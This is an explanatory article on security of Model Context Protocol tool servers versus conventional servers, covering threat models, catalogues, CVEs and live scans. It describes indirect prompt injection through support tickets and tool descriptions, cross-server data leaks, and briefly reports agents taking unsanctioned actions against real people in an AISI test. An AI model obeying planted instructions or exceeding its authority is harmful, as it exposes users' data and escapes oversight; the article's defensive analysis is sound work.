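# Security of AI tool-integration layers compared with traditional server security

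## What a tool-integration layer is and what server security assumes

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot look up an order or send an email. A tool-integration layer is the software that connects the model to systems that can. It gives the model a list of operations ("tools") and finds any tool calls in the model's output, which are structured requests containing a tool name and arguments. It then runs the requested operation and adds the result to the text the model works from next. The programs that carry out tool calls are ordinary servers. They hold credentials, accept requests and access real data, so most of what people know about defending servers applies to them, but it is hard to say where that knowledge stops being enough. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), lists authentication, authorisation and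 input validation as still necessary, and adds that such systems bring risks that established defences do not adequately address.

In 2023 OpenAI offered two early forms of tool-integration layer, ChatGPT plugins and function calling, but both needed connectors specific to one vendor. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard on 25 November 2024. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. The protocol began as a local tool for a single user, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, Google followed, and in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of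 the MCP development kits above 400 million a month, a fourfold rise within the year. By late November the company's figure had passed 700 million, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. Automated builds probably account for much of that, so the count is a poor measure of how many companies use the protocol. The number of exposed endpoints is more useful to defenders. Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that by May 2026 the internet-scanning firm Censys could see more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints.

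### The classic server threat model

A threat model states what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and how. Much of the work in building one is finding the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. For a company's billing website, the main boundary is between the internet and the web server, and the server has to treat everything that arrives from the internet as possibly hostile.

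Suppose a server receives a request for invoice 5120. It first authenticates the caller, which means establishing who is asking, usually from a password, session cookie or token. It then checks that the caller's account owns the invoice, and validates the input by confirming that the invoice number is a number. Finally, it runs code that a developer wrote months earlier and that does the same thing for everyone. An outsider can send any request, but the request supplies only data, and the developer has already decided what the server does with it.

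Many classic attacks defeat one of these steps. SQL injection, for example, works when a server pastes the caller's text into a database command, so part of the text runs as a command. The standard fix is to send the command and the text to the database separately.

Padilla tested public MCP servers against this kind of attacker, an outsider without credentials who can send arbitrary HTTP requests, has never seen the source code and does not intercept anyone else's traffic. The assets at risk were the data behind the server, the other machines on its private network, and the ability to run code on it. The attack neither involves nor requires a language model, because anyone with a script can attack a public tool server directly, as they would any other web service.

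Defenders often check a threat model for gaps using STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999.

| Threat | What it breaks | Example on an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker logs in with a stolen session cookie |
| Tampering | Integrity | A buyer edits the price field in an order before submitting it |
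| Repudiation | Accountability | An employee deletes a record and denies it, and the server kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer changes the invoice number in a web address and gets someone else's invoice |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests stops the site from answering real customers |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user opens an administrator's page because the server checks the login but not the role |

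All six can happen to a tool server. People who catalogue MCP threats tend to keep the old list and add to it. The taxonomy from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, separates traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new attack routes.

### One tool call, message by message

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application. It creates clients, which run inside it and each connect to exactly one server. The tool server is a program that offers and executes tools.

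A company might give its support staff an assistant with three tools. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `query_customers` searches the customer database, and `send_reply` emails an answer. A ticket server offers `read_ticket` and `send_reply`, and a separate database server offers `query_customers`. An employee types "Please deal with ticket 4182."

The host first has to find out which tools exist. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of every tool. A definition contains a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. For `read_ticket`, the description might be "Returns the full text of a support ticket", and the schema might require one string called `ticket_id`. The host then merges the lists from all its servers and makes them available to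 the model, as the Model Context Protocol documentation describes. The definitions become part of the model's context, which is all the text it receives before producing its next output. The descriptions help determine which tool the model picks, whereas in an ordinary programming interface a function's description is only documentation, and deleting it would not change how the software runs.

The context now holds the company's standing instructions, three tool definitions and the employee's sentence. From these the model generates a tool name and arguments. Nothing has happened on any server yet. The output is still text, and the host has to recognise it as a tool call and route it to the right client, which sends the request. In simplified form:

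```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4182" }
  }
}
```

The full message also includes a request number and metadata with the client's protocol version and capabilities. Over HTTP, the client repeats the method and tool name in the headers so that a gateway can route the call without parsing the body.

On arrival the request gets roughly the classic treatment. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, servers must validate all inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. The ticket server checks the argument, runs its fixed lookup code and answers:

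```json
{
  "result": {
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "From: dana@example.com. You charged me twice for order 77310. Please refund one payment."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client passes the result to the host, the host appends it to the context, and the model runs again. The context now includes an email address and an order number from the customer's message. The model generates a `query_customers` call with the address as its argument, and the host adds the returned database record to the context. The model then generates a third call, to `send_reply`, with a recipient and a message composed from everything in the context. In total, the employee's one sentence led to three requests across the two servers.

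If a server rejects an argument, such as a date in the wrong format, the specification recommends that the client also pass the error text to the model so that the model can correct the argument and try again. A web form similarly shows a person what to correct, but a model can retry without anyone watching.

Whether anyone watches depends on the host. The maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. Under the specification, there should always be a human in the loop who can deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how users interact with tools. A host can therefore conform to MCP whether it asks the employee before every reply or never asks.

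The architecture's design principles say that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. The ticket server therefore can't directly see what the database returned. But it does receive whatever the model writes into the arguments of `send_reply`, and the assistant must be able to put facts from the database into replies to do this job. The servers are isolated from each other, but by default there is no isolation between their data inside the model's context.

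### Where the server runs, and which version it speaks

Tool servers can be set up in two ways. In the local setup, which Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange messages over the standard input and output streams, one message per line. The server runs under the user's identity, with access to the user's files and environment. Padilla notes that remote networks cannot reach it. Assessing such a server is more like assessing a program installed on a laptop than assessing a website.

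A remote server is an independent process that can serve many clients. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server exposes a single web address. The client sends each message to that address in a separate HTTP POST, and the server replies with either one JSON object or a stream of events that ends in the response. Because this is a web service, the whole classic threat model applies to it. Padilla points out that the usual cloud platforms give the server a public hostname and enforce no authentication of their own, so anyone on the internet can call it unless the developer adds access control.

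Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the transport determines only how messages travel, not what they mean. In the help-desk example, the vendor of the ticket system would probably run the ticket server remotely, while the company might run the database server as a local process alongside the assistant. The model would receive all three tools in one list, with no indication of where each one runs.

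The flow above has applied since the revision of 28 July 2026. Earlier versions began with a handshake in which the client sent an `initialize` request. A remote server could answer with a session identifier that every later request had to include, which tied the client to the server instance that issued it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both the handshake and the session identifier. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can make an optional `server/discover` call to learn what a server supports. If a server has to remember something between calls, such as an open shopping cart, it returns an identifier in a tool result, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. Servers can also no longer send their own requests to the client. A server that needs confirmation during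 a call replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the call with the answer included.

Much of the security literature describes the older flow. The NSA published its guidance two months before the revision, and Padilla, who scanned servers during July 2026, still describes every session as opening with a handshake. Findings about session identifiers therefore apply only to servers that use an older version (some will for a while, since software can support both). Findings about tool descriptions, arguments and results still apply, because the revision kept `tools/list` and `tools/call` in the same roles. SecurityWeek interprets the revision as moving security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The details will keep changing. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), two of the protocol's lead maintainers, announced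 a schedule of two releases a year.

### The assumption that changes

On a conventional server, authentication establishes who is making a request and, usually implicitly, whose intent the request expresses. A customer who logs in and asks for invoice 5120 wants that invoice, and a program that calls another company's server sends the requests its developer chose. If an authenticated caller does damage, either the caller meant to, someone stole the credential, or the caller's software has a bug that a developer can find and fix.

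That inference fails for the help-desk assistant. The credential is valid and the host is the company's own, but the model produced the request from a context written by at least four parties: the company, whoever wrote the tool descriptions, the employee, and Dana, who wrote the ticket. The server receives a tool name and arguments, with no reliable record of whose words led to them. Padilla traces several vulnerability classes to the fact that an agent reads tool descriptions and resource contents as trusted context before it generates the arguments for a call.

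Suppose the ticket had ended with a request to copy the reply, with the payment history included, to an accountant at another address. The request may be legitimate, and the model may well comply. If it does, every check on both servers passes: the token is valid, the assistant has permission to use the tools, the arguments fit the schema, and the code does what its developer intended. The network messages could be identical even if someone other than the account holder wrote the ticket. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for deliberately planting instructions in content that a model will read.

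Cross-site request forgery is a milder case of this problem that websites already defend against. A hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and the request arrives with a valid cookie. To block this, sites require each request to include a secret value that only their own pages contain, which shows that the request came from one of those pages. A similar check does little for a tool server, because harmful and ordinary calls both come from the expected host through the same client.

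The result is easy to classify under STRIDE as information disclosure, but the cause is harder to classify. The attacker wrote to customer support, which is open to the public, and nobody spoofed the employee's login or altered a message in transit. It is debatable whether text in a ticket counts as tampering with the model's context.

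## Listing who can influence a tool call

Assessing the help-desk assistant starts with two lists. The first contains everyone who can send a request to a tool server, and an ordinary security review already produces it by following network addresses and credentials. The second contains everyone who can write text that ends up in the model's context. The assessor compiles it by going through the context piece by piece and asking who could have written each part. Dana, the customer who complained about a double charge, is only on the second list. She has no account on either tool server, but the model composes its call to `send_reply` partly from her words.

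Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, name tool descriptions, uploaded documents and responses from other services as places where an attacker's text can enter. For the help desk, the two lists combine like this:

| Who | Can they send a request to a tool server? | Can they write into the model's context? | Does a classic threat model list them? |
|---|---|---|---|
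| Network attacker | Yes, to the remote ticket server | Only by altering traffic or breaking into a server | Yes |
| Employee using the assistant | Yes, through the assistant | Yes, by typing or pasting | Yes |
| Ticket author | No | Yes, through the result of `read_ticket` | Partly, as a source of malformed data |
| Operator of the ticket server | No need, since the operator runs it | Yes, through tool definitions, results and error messages | Partly, as a supplier who might leak or misuse data |
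| Publisher of the database-server package | No need, since the code already has the database password | Yes, through tool definitions and results | Yes, as a supply-chain risk |
| Operators of other connected servers | No | Yes, through their own definitions and results | No |

The ticket author is marked "partly" because people securing a conventional ticket system already guard against customers who submit malicious code, such as a fragment of SQL or a script that runs in an employee's browser. They do this by making sure that no software executes the ticket as code. This does not block a polite request for the payment history, which contains nothing to escape or strip out.

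The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes a demonstration similar to the help-desk case. Researchers planted instructions in support-ticket data for AI tools such as the code editor Cursor. The tools could then expose private database tables through a connected MCP server for Supabase, a database platform. The server had direct access to the database and more tools and privileges than the job required. The demonstration shows that this route exists, but not how many attackers use it.

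If customers fill in their own names and addresses, Dana can also influence a tool call through those fields, because `query_customers` returns them. An assessor who looks only at the ticket text would miss this route.

The last row has no real counterpart on an ordinary network, where a calendar supplier with no connection to the customer database can't affect what anyone asks that database. If an employee connects a calendar server to the assistant, however, the calendar tool's description is in the same context as the customer records, so it can affect what the assistant asks. The NSA recounts a case in which researchers added a malicious server to a setup that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. Although the two servers never exchanged a message directly, the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp messages from the trusted server without notifying the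 user or getting approval.

All of this assumes the company knows which servers its employees have connected. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "shadow" servers, which people install without approval or monitoring, as a separate threat, and the NSA recommends scanning the network for them regularly because they may change ports. Sometimes a server is connected without anyone deciding to connect it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) describes configuration files that attackers hide in code repositories. When a developer opens the project, the development environment loads the file and connects to the attacker's server. For developers' machines, the inventory should therefore also include anyone who can add a file to the repositories that developers open.

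### How the deployment changes the list

Who can reach a server depends mostly on where it runs and who else uses it. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three arrangements.

In the all-local arrangement, client and server share one machine. If they communicate over standard input and output, a network attacker has no address to send requests to. If the server uses HTTP instead, a web page can sometimes reach it through DNS rebinding. The attacker points the page's domain name at the employee's machine, and the browser then sends the page's requests to the local server. The Coalition for Secure AI strongly recommends standard input and output for this reason. The package publisher becomes more dangerous in this arrangement, because the publisher's code runs with the employee's privileges. The recommended remedy is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available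 to the server.

A single-tenant server runs remotely but serves only one organisation. The network attacker is back on the list, so the client and server have to authenticate each other's connection to establish a trust boundary. The employee's machine also holds a token worth stealing. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to keep such tokens in the operating system's protected storage and to let clients connect only to approved servers.

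Several customers share a multi-tenant server, so the list should also include the provider's other customers, who are missing from the table. In May 2025, a flaw in how the work-management company Asana separated its customers mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. Any shared web service can have a flaw like this, and the Asana flaw did not require anyone to mislead a model. The Coalition for Secure AI asks developers of multi-tenant servers to keep customers strongly separated, for example by using a different encryption key for each one. It also advises customers to choose a server hosted by the service provider over one from a third party, which removes one operator from the list.

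The help-desk assistant's database server is local and its ticket server is probably multi-tenant, so each needs its own assessment.

Official advice on local servers differs. The NSA says to prefer a local server whenever the data is private. The Coalition for Secure AI considers an all-local setup appropriate for development and personal use, but warns that it may not provide enough isolation for production systems with sensitive data. The two seem to have different actors in mind. Running a server locally keeps private data away from an outside operator, but it also puts the publisher's code on a machine with many other things worth stealing. For the customer database, a reasonable compromise is to run the server on hardware the company controls, in a sandbox, under an account that can reach only that database.

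Moving a server does nothing about Dana, though. Her ticket enters the context in all three arrangements.

### Servers that ask things of clients

On the web, browsers send requests and servers respond. The NSA argues that MCP reverses this pattern because its servers are often expected to query connected clients and sometimes to execute actions for them. It adds that defenders have not traced the resulting attack paths well. The reversal is only partial, since an ordinary tool call still goes from client to server.

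Sampling lets a server ask the host's model to generate text for it, and elicitation lets a server ask the user for information or confirmation. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a malicious server can use sampling to send instructions straight to the model. It recommends elicitation as a defence, since a server can use it to check with the user before a risky action. However, a dishonest operator could also use elicitation to ask an employee for information the server should not have.

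Since the July 2026 revision, a server can put such a question only in its reply to a call, so a dishonest operator has to wait for the next call.

A traditional server security review aims to protect the server from its callers. A review of a tool-integration layer should also consider the server's operator a possible attacker, and not only because the operator can influence what the model reads. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a client-side connector package. While the connector was setting up a login, a malicious server could supply a crafted web address that made the connector run commands on the client's machine. This is ordinary command injection from server to client, and it works without a language model. Shen and colleagues say the flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments, a figure that measures exposure rather than break-ins.

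A hostile web server can send a page whose scripts make further requests, so browsers have enforced a same-origin policy for decades. This policy generally stops a script from one site from reading another site's data. A model's context has no such rule by default. The NSA recommends treating agents, plugins, models and end users as separate trust zones, and grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Tools that read health records, for example, would go in a separate, more tightly controlled group from public weather tools. For the help desk, this means keeping the calendar server off any assistant that can query customer records, unless someone has vetted that server as carefully as the database server.

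### Checking the list against published catalogues

An inventory of people can still omit some of the ways they might attack. To find these, an assessor can go through a published list of threats to MCP systems and ask which person in the inventory could carry out each one. Several groups have published such lists, and three of them divide up the problem quite differently.

| Catalogue | Entries | How it sorts them |
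|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | 34 | By novelty: 7 specific to MCP, 8 known threats that change under MCP, 19 conventional |
| Shen and colleagues | 38 | By the kind of fix required, in five groups |
| Huang and colleagues | 57 | By component: host and client 10, model 13, tool server 19, data stores 10, authorisation server 5 |

The Coalition for Secure AI comes closest to identifying which threats carry over from ordinary server security. Its 19 conventional threats include stolen tokens, command injection and reading files outside the permitted folder. Its middle tier contains old problems in a new form. For example, flooding a service with requests is an old attack, but when the operator pays for each model call, it can also run up a large bill, which the Coalition calls "denial of wallet". This tier also includes approval fatigue, where users see so many permission prompts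 that they click through them without reading.

The seven threats in the top tier are a mixed bag:

- identity spoofing
- tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description
- poisoning of a tool's whole schema
- poisoning of the content that tools return
- servers or tools with deceptively similar names
- shadow servers
- overreliance on the model, where developers build an overly permissive tool and count on the model to use it safely

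Spoofing is the S in STRIDE, and publishers of malicious packages have long used names that resemble those of popular packages. The three kinds of poisoning and the overreliance require a model, so by a stricter standard, perhaps four of the seven threats are new to someone who knows servers. Prompt injection, however, is newer to such a reader than its tier suggests. It sits in the middle tier as a known threat, but people know it from language-model applications, and a conventional server has nothing like it.

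Even so, more than half of the threats on the list are ordinary server security problems, and a team that dropped its old checklist would leave them unexamined.

Shen and colleagues started with the protocol, asking at each layer what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They then compared the candidate threats with existing lists and kept only those with documented evidence of a successful attack, whether in production or only in a laboratory. They grouped the remaining threats by remedy, which makes it easier to divide up the work. For example, poisoned descriptions need checks on tool definitions, while impersonated servers need cryptographic proof of identity. Roughly a third of the 38 categories fall under identity, trust and supply chain.

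A list like this is good for finding gaps. Shen and colleagues compared theirs with five security products for MCP and concluded that together they cover at most 18 of the 38 categories. Even that count may be too high, because their product-by-product breakdown names only ten different categories. None of the five products covers indirect prompt injection, which is Dana's route into the assistant. The comparison only matches products to categories, so a product that covers a category could still miss most attacks in it.

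Huang and colleagues, at the New York Institute of Technology, applied STRIDE to five components. Their tables list 22 tampering threats, 16 information disclosure, 7 denial of service, 6 spoofing, 5 elevation of privilege and 1 repudiation. They classify prompt injection as tampering, whereas Shen and colleagues classify it as information disclosure, so practitioners haven't settled whether hostile text in a ticket counts as tampering with the context. The breakdown by component is still useful for checking coverage. It includes the server that issues access tokens, called the authorisation server, which is missing from the help-desk table. Someone who broke into the authorisation server's database could take valid tokens and call a tool server directly.

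The totals are not very informative, because they depend on how finely each paper divides the threats. The Coalition for Secure AI has one entry for prompt injection, while Shen and colleagues split it into direct and indirect injection on the grounds that the two require different detection methods. Splitting the entry raises the total without changing how often anyone attempts the attack. Huang and colleagues list only one repudiation threat, insufficient logging, but it deserves more weight than one entry out of 57, since a company without logs may be unable to investigate any of the other 56.

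The lists also have overlapping origins. Huang and colleagues took many of their threats and severity ratings from a top-25 list by the security firm Adversa AI. Shen and colleagues cite the same list, and Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI is one of the leads of the group behind the Coalition for Secure AI document. A threat's appearance in all three catalogues is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

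Could scores do what counts can't? Huang and colleagues also rated every threat with DREAD, another method from Microsoft. It gives up to ten points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and adds them up to a maximum of 50. Seven threats reach 40 or more:

| Threat | DREAD score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50 |
| Command injection | 47.5 |
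| Tool poisoning | 46.5 |
| Remote code execution | 45 |
| Unauthenticated access | 44 |
| Denial of service | 42.5 |
| Confused deputy (a privileged program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it) | 42 |

Only prompt injection and tool poisoning depend on a model. This fits the Coalition for Secure AI's tiers, but the agreement isn't independent support because of the shared sources.

The scores are judgements about severity, not measurements of harm. Exposure of data between customers gets only 15 points, partly because Huang and colleagues assume it affects an individual user and is difficult or impossible to reproduce. But the Asana flaw affected up to 1,000 enterprises. An assessor who ranked work by these scores would put tenant isolation near the bottom, which is probably wrong for any company that uses a shared server.

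"Excessive agency", in which a model makes unsafe or unauthorised decisions, also scores zero for reproducibility. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that agents attempting a cyber-security challenge took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, without an attacker directing them. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber-safety filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so the rate is a poor guide to what would happen at an ordinary help desk. The result is still reason enough to add the model itself to the inventory, because it can exceed its authority even when no other party listed intends harm.

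## Checking for ordinary server flaws

Many of the attacks available to the people in the inventory predate language models. A network attacker needs only a server with a mistake in its code, and testers have looked for such mistakes on websites for decades. Most of their methods also work on tool servers. Developers often validate input loosely on an internal service because only their own software calls it, but this is unsafe on a tool server. The help-desk assistant is the company's own software, but the model inside it may have copied an argument from Dana's ticket. A tool server should therefore treat every argument as if it came from the open internet.

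### Five familiar flaws and their fixes

Command injection happens when a server builds an operating-system command by inserting text from a request. The shell that interprets the command treats some punctuation as the end of one command and the start of another, so an attacker can add a command that runs with the server's privileges. To avoid this, developers should call a library function or start the program without a shell. SQL injection is the same mistake in a database query. Padilla found it in `lectorium-corpus-mcp`, a document-search server that inserted the search term directly into its query. He sent a term that made the query's condition true for every row, and the response was much larger than usual.

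Untrusted text can also be pasted into code before any server is running. Orval, a code generator that can produce MCP code from a web API's published specification, used to copy the specification's summary text straight into that code. He, Patel and Wang (2026) explain in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* that a malicious specification could therefore run commands on the developer's machine. Orval version 7.18.0 sanitises the text.

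In path traversal, a file request includes steps up to a parent folder, which take it outside the folder the server is supposed to share. The server should first work out the final, absolute path and then check that it lies inside the permitted folder. If it checks first, an attacker may get past the check with a different spelling of the same path. Anthropic's Git server failed to confine paths properly until a release in December 2025. Padilla also found path traversal in the cursor, the marker that a client sends back to get the next page of a long list. Developers may not think of the cursor as user input. His scanner flagged 24 servers for accepting manipulated cursors or resource addresses, but a change in response length was enough for it to flag a server, so some of the 24 may be false alarms.

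In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to fetch a web address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as an internal database or the metadata service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Any tool that fetches web pages could be vulnerable. Padilla pointed the `fetch_url` tool of a document-processing server called epwforge at Amazon's metadata address, and the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for his baseline. He concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, the credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a metadata service normally responds in milliseconds, so the connection may have failed and timed out.

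The maintainers of epwforge limited the tool to approved domains, which is the standard fix. A server has to apply that limit to every request it makes. IBM's bulletin *Langflow is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery* reports that some components of Langflow, a popular program for building AI agents, never called its existing address check. Another component followed redirects, which can send a request from a permitted address to a forbidden one. The severity of an SSRF flaw depends on what the server can reach and who can use it. IBM scored a different Langflow SSRF flaw at only 4.3 out of 10 because the attacker needs an account and gains limited information.

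DNS rebinding lets a web page reach a local server over HTTP. It gets past the browser's same-origin policy because browsers identify a site mainly by its domain name. When the attacker points that name at the visitor's machine, the browser still treats it as the same site. The local server can detect the attack by checking the Host header, which still contains the attacker's domain name. MCP's official TypeScript development kit left this protection off by default until version 1.24.0. Many projects build on the kit, so He and colleagues argue that a fix there spreads widely once those projects update.

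Developers often excuse missing authentication in local software. MCP Inspector, the protocol's official testing tool, runs a small web service on the developer's machine that can start other programs. Before version 0.14.1, this service accepted requests without credentials, so a malicious web page could make it run commands. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49596 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws. Version 0.14.1 fixed it by requiring a secret token with each request.

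### What the vulnerability records can count

He and colleagues, who work at Visa and Palo Alto Networks, published the first curated set of MCP entries from that catalogue in November 2026. Their search for "MCP" and the protocol's full name returned 119 records up to February 2026. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108, of which 72 were unrelated to the protocol because "MCP" also refers to things such as chip packaging and Linux drivers. The researchers then dropped 12 more that mentioned MCP only in passing or were incomplete or unconfirmed, leaving 24.

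Their list labels each flaw by type and by the kind of software that contained it:

| Type of flaw | Tool servers | Clients | Development kits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Other remote code execution | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

Sixteen of the 24 flaws are command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine. He et al. trace 18 of the 24 to poor input validation, four to weak access control and three to gaps in the protocol, with some overlap. None of the six cases they examine in detail needed a new attack technique.

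They list 13 flaws in clients and development kits, of which 8 are command injection or remote code execution. This doesn't support their claim that such flaws tend to be of other kinds, such as unauthorised access and DNS rebinding. An assessor should therefore test the host application as well as the servers for injection, particularly since a hostile server can supply much of the text that a client processes.

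Twenty-four records are too few for precise percentages, and the set is incomplete even for its period. He and colleagues say they kept every high-severity case known from public advisories, yet the list omits both MCP Inspector and `mcp-remote`, the connector that a malicious server could exploit during login. Twenty of the 24 records give only the year of disclosure, so they show little about whether flaws are becoming more common. Nearly nine in ten of all the records are rated high or critical, but people may be less likely to report minor flaws.

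A bigger problem for this comparison is that a CVE usually identifies a defect in a particular product, which somebody can then patch. If a dishonest operator writes a misleading tool description, there may be no defective product to list, and He and colleagues distinguish such attacks from the flaws they study. The records therefore show that ordinary flaws are common among reported MCP defects, but not that attacks through the model are rare.

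In *MCP at First Glance*, Hasan and colleagues (2025) ran automated analysis on the source code of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. They found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% (about 137 servers) and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% (about 104). These rates are much closer than the CVE records might suggest. Both depend on what the analysis tools can recognise, though, and suspicious wording in a description isn't proof that anyone intended an attack. Padilla adds that code analysis misses how an operator has configured a live server, including whether its access controls work.

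### Testing servers on the live internet

Padilla tested live servers. In July 2026 he collected addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, package registries and internet-scanning services, and ran four scans between 15 and 24 July. He confirmed 640 different MCP servers and tested 414 of them with a program that runs 34 kinds of check. After manual review, he reported 68 flaws to maintainers. Nineteen were public when he wrote the paper, and the other 49 were still confidential to give the maintainers time to fix them.

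The paper stresses what is new. Padilla writes that MCP introduces attack surfaces "with no direct analogues in web security" and that existing security tools do not test for them. His results, sorted here by whether an ordinary web test would look for the same problem, are mostly familiar:

| Finding | Servers flagged, of 414 | Familiar from web testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing authentication | 380 | Yes |
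| Malformed messages accepted | 52 | Yes |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | No |
| Command injection, including SQL | 38 | Yes |
| Input rules bypassed | 31 | Yes |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | Yes |
| Manipulated cursors or resource addresses | 24 | Yes |
| Prompt injection | 22 | No |
| Secrets exposed in responses | 18 | Yes |
| Supply-chain warning signs | 14 | Yes |

A server can appear in several rows of the table. Path traversal through cursors involves the same mistake and the same fix as ordinary path traversal, although Padilla treats it as native to the protocol. His case is stronger for testing software, because a web scanner without MCP support won't recognize cursors or send hostile ones. A testing team can keep its existing list of flaws to check for, but it needs software that can list a server's tools, read their schemas and call them.

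The counts in the table are less reliable than the 68 reported flaws because they come from automated checks, and Padilla has not yet measured how often those checks are wrong. He worked alone, so nobody else repeated his manual review. He left out denial-of-service tests because they might have disrupted the servers, and he could not test local servers that communicate over standard input and output.

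Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared by 24 July. Some were probably previews or experiments that their developers never meant to keep online. Servers with critical findings disappeared less often, 9 out of 41 (22%), although the numbers are small. A company assessing its own systems may therefore find that its list of servers is out of date within days. A vulnerable server's disappearance also doesn't show that anyone fixed it, because the same code may reappear at another address.

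The total number of exposed servers is also unclear. Padilla's figure of about 21,000 comes from a single Censys query on 1 May 2026, while a count for April, also attributed to Censys, is 12,520. Growth of 68% within a month is possible, but the two counts may have used different definitions of an MCP server. Padilla's query counted whatever Censys labels as an MCP service, while his own scans counted only servers that completed an MCP handshake. The query behind the April figure is unpublished, so the two counts can't be reconciled, and neither the difference between them nor the larger number is a sound measure of growth. A safer estimate is that more than ten thousand servers were exposed in spring 2026.

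### Does a public server need OAuth?

Padilla reports that 380 of the 414 tested servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access through a token without sharing a password. An earlier study of 7,973 servers by Zhou and colleagues, which Padilla cites, also found that most lacked OAuth.

A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. In the 21 July scan, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers, about 23%, offered tools to callers without credentials. This figure is more useful for judging exposure than the number of servers without OAuth, although he warns that many of the fixed tokens he documented were predictable or even empty.

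His selection of servers also raised the 91.8% figure. He left out servers that rejected his first probes, and says he tested only servers that required no authentication. Well-protected servers were therefore less likely to be among the 414, so the percentage is weak evidence about MCP servers as a whole.

Some servers are meant to be public. A weather service that returns the same forecast to everyone has no private data to protect, so OAuth would mostly add work for its users. The operator may still want to limit the rate of calls, or issue API keys if each call costs money. Requiring a login wouldn't have fixed the document-search server's SQL injection, since anyone with an account could still have exploited it.

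Langflow users can publish a workflow, called a flow, for anyone to run without logging in. The public address also accepted a replacement for the stored flow, and the server ran any Python code in the replacement without restrictions. Aviral Srivastava, who discovered the flaw (CVE-2026-33017), pointed out that requiring a login would break public flows and instead recommended removing the option to send a replacement, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026).

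So the assessor should ask what an anonymous caller can do with each tool, and whether the operator would willingly let everyone do it. On the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that advertised running system commands without authentication. He identified them largely by their names and descriptions, and some may run in disposable sandboxes built for the purpose. Unless the operator can demonstrate such a sandbox, a tool that runs system commands needs authentication and probably shouldn't be on the public internet.

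### Who has to check a launch command?

A client starts a local tool server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP does this is a design flaw. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers had been examining GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users enter the command to launch their own tool server. Any system command entered there ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher. If the command didn't start a working tool server, the user saw an error, but only after the command had run. OX traced the behaviour to Anthropic's MCP code.

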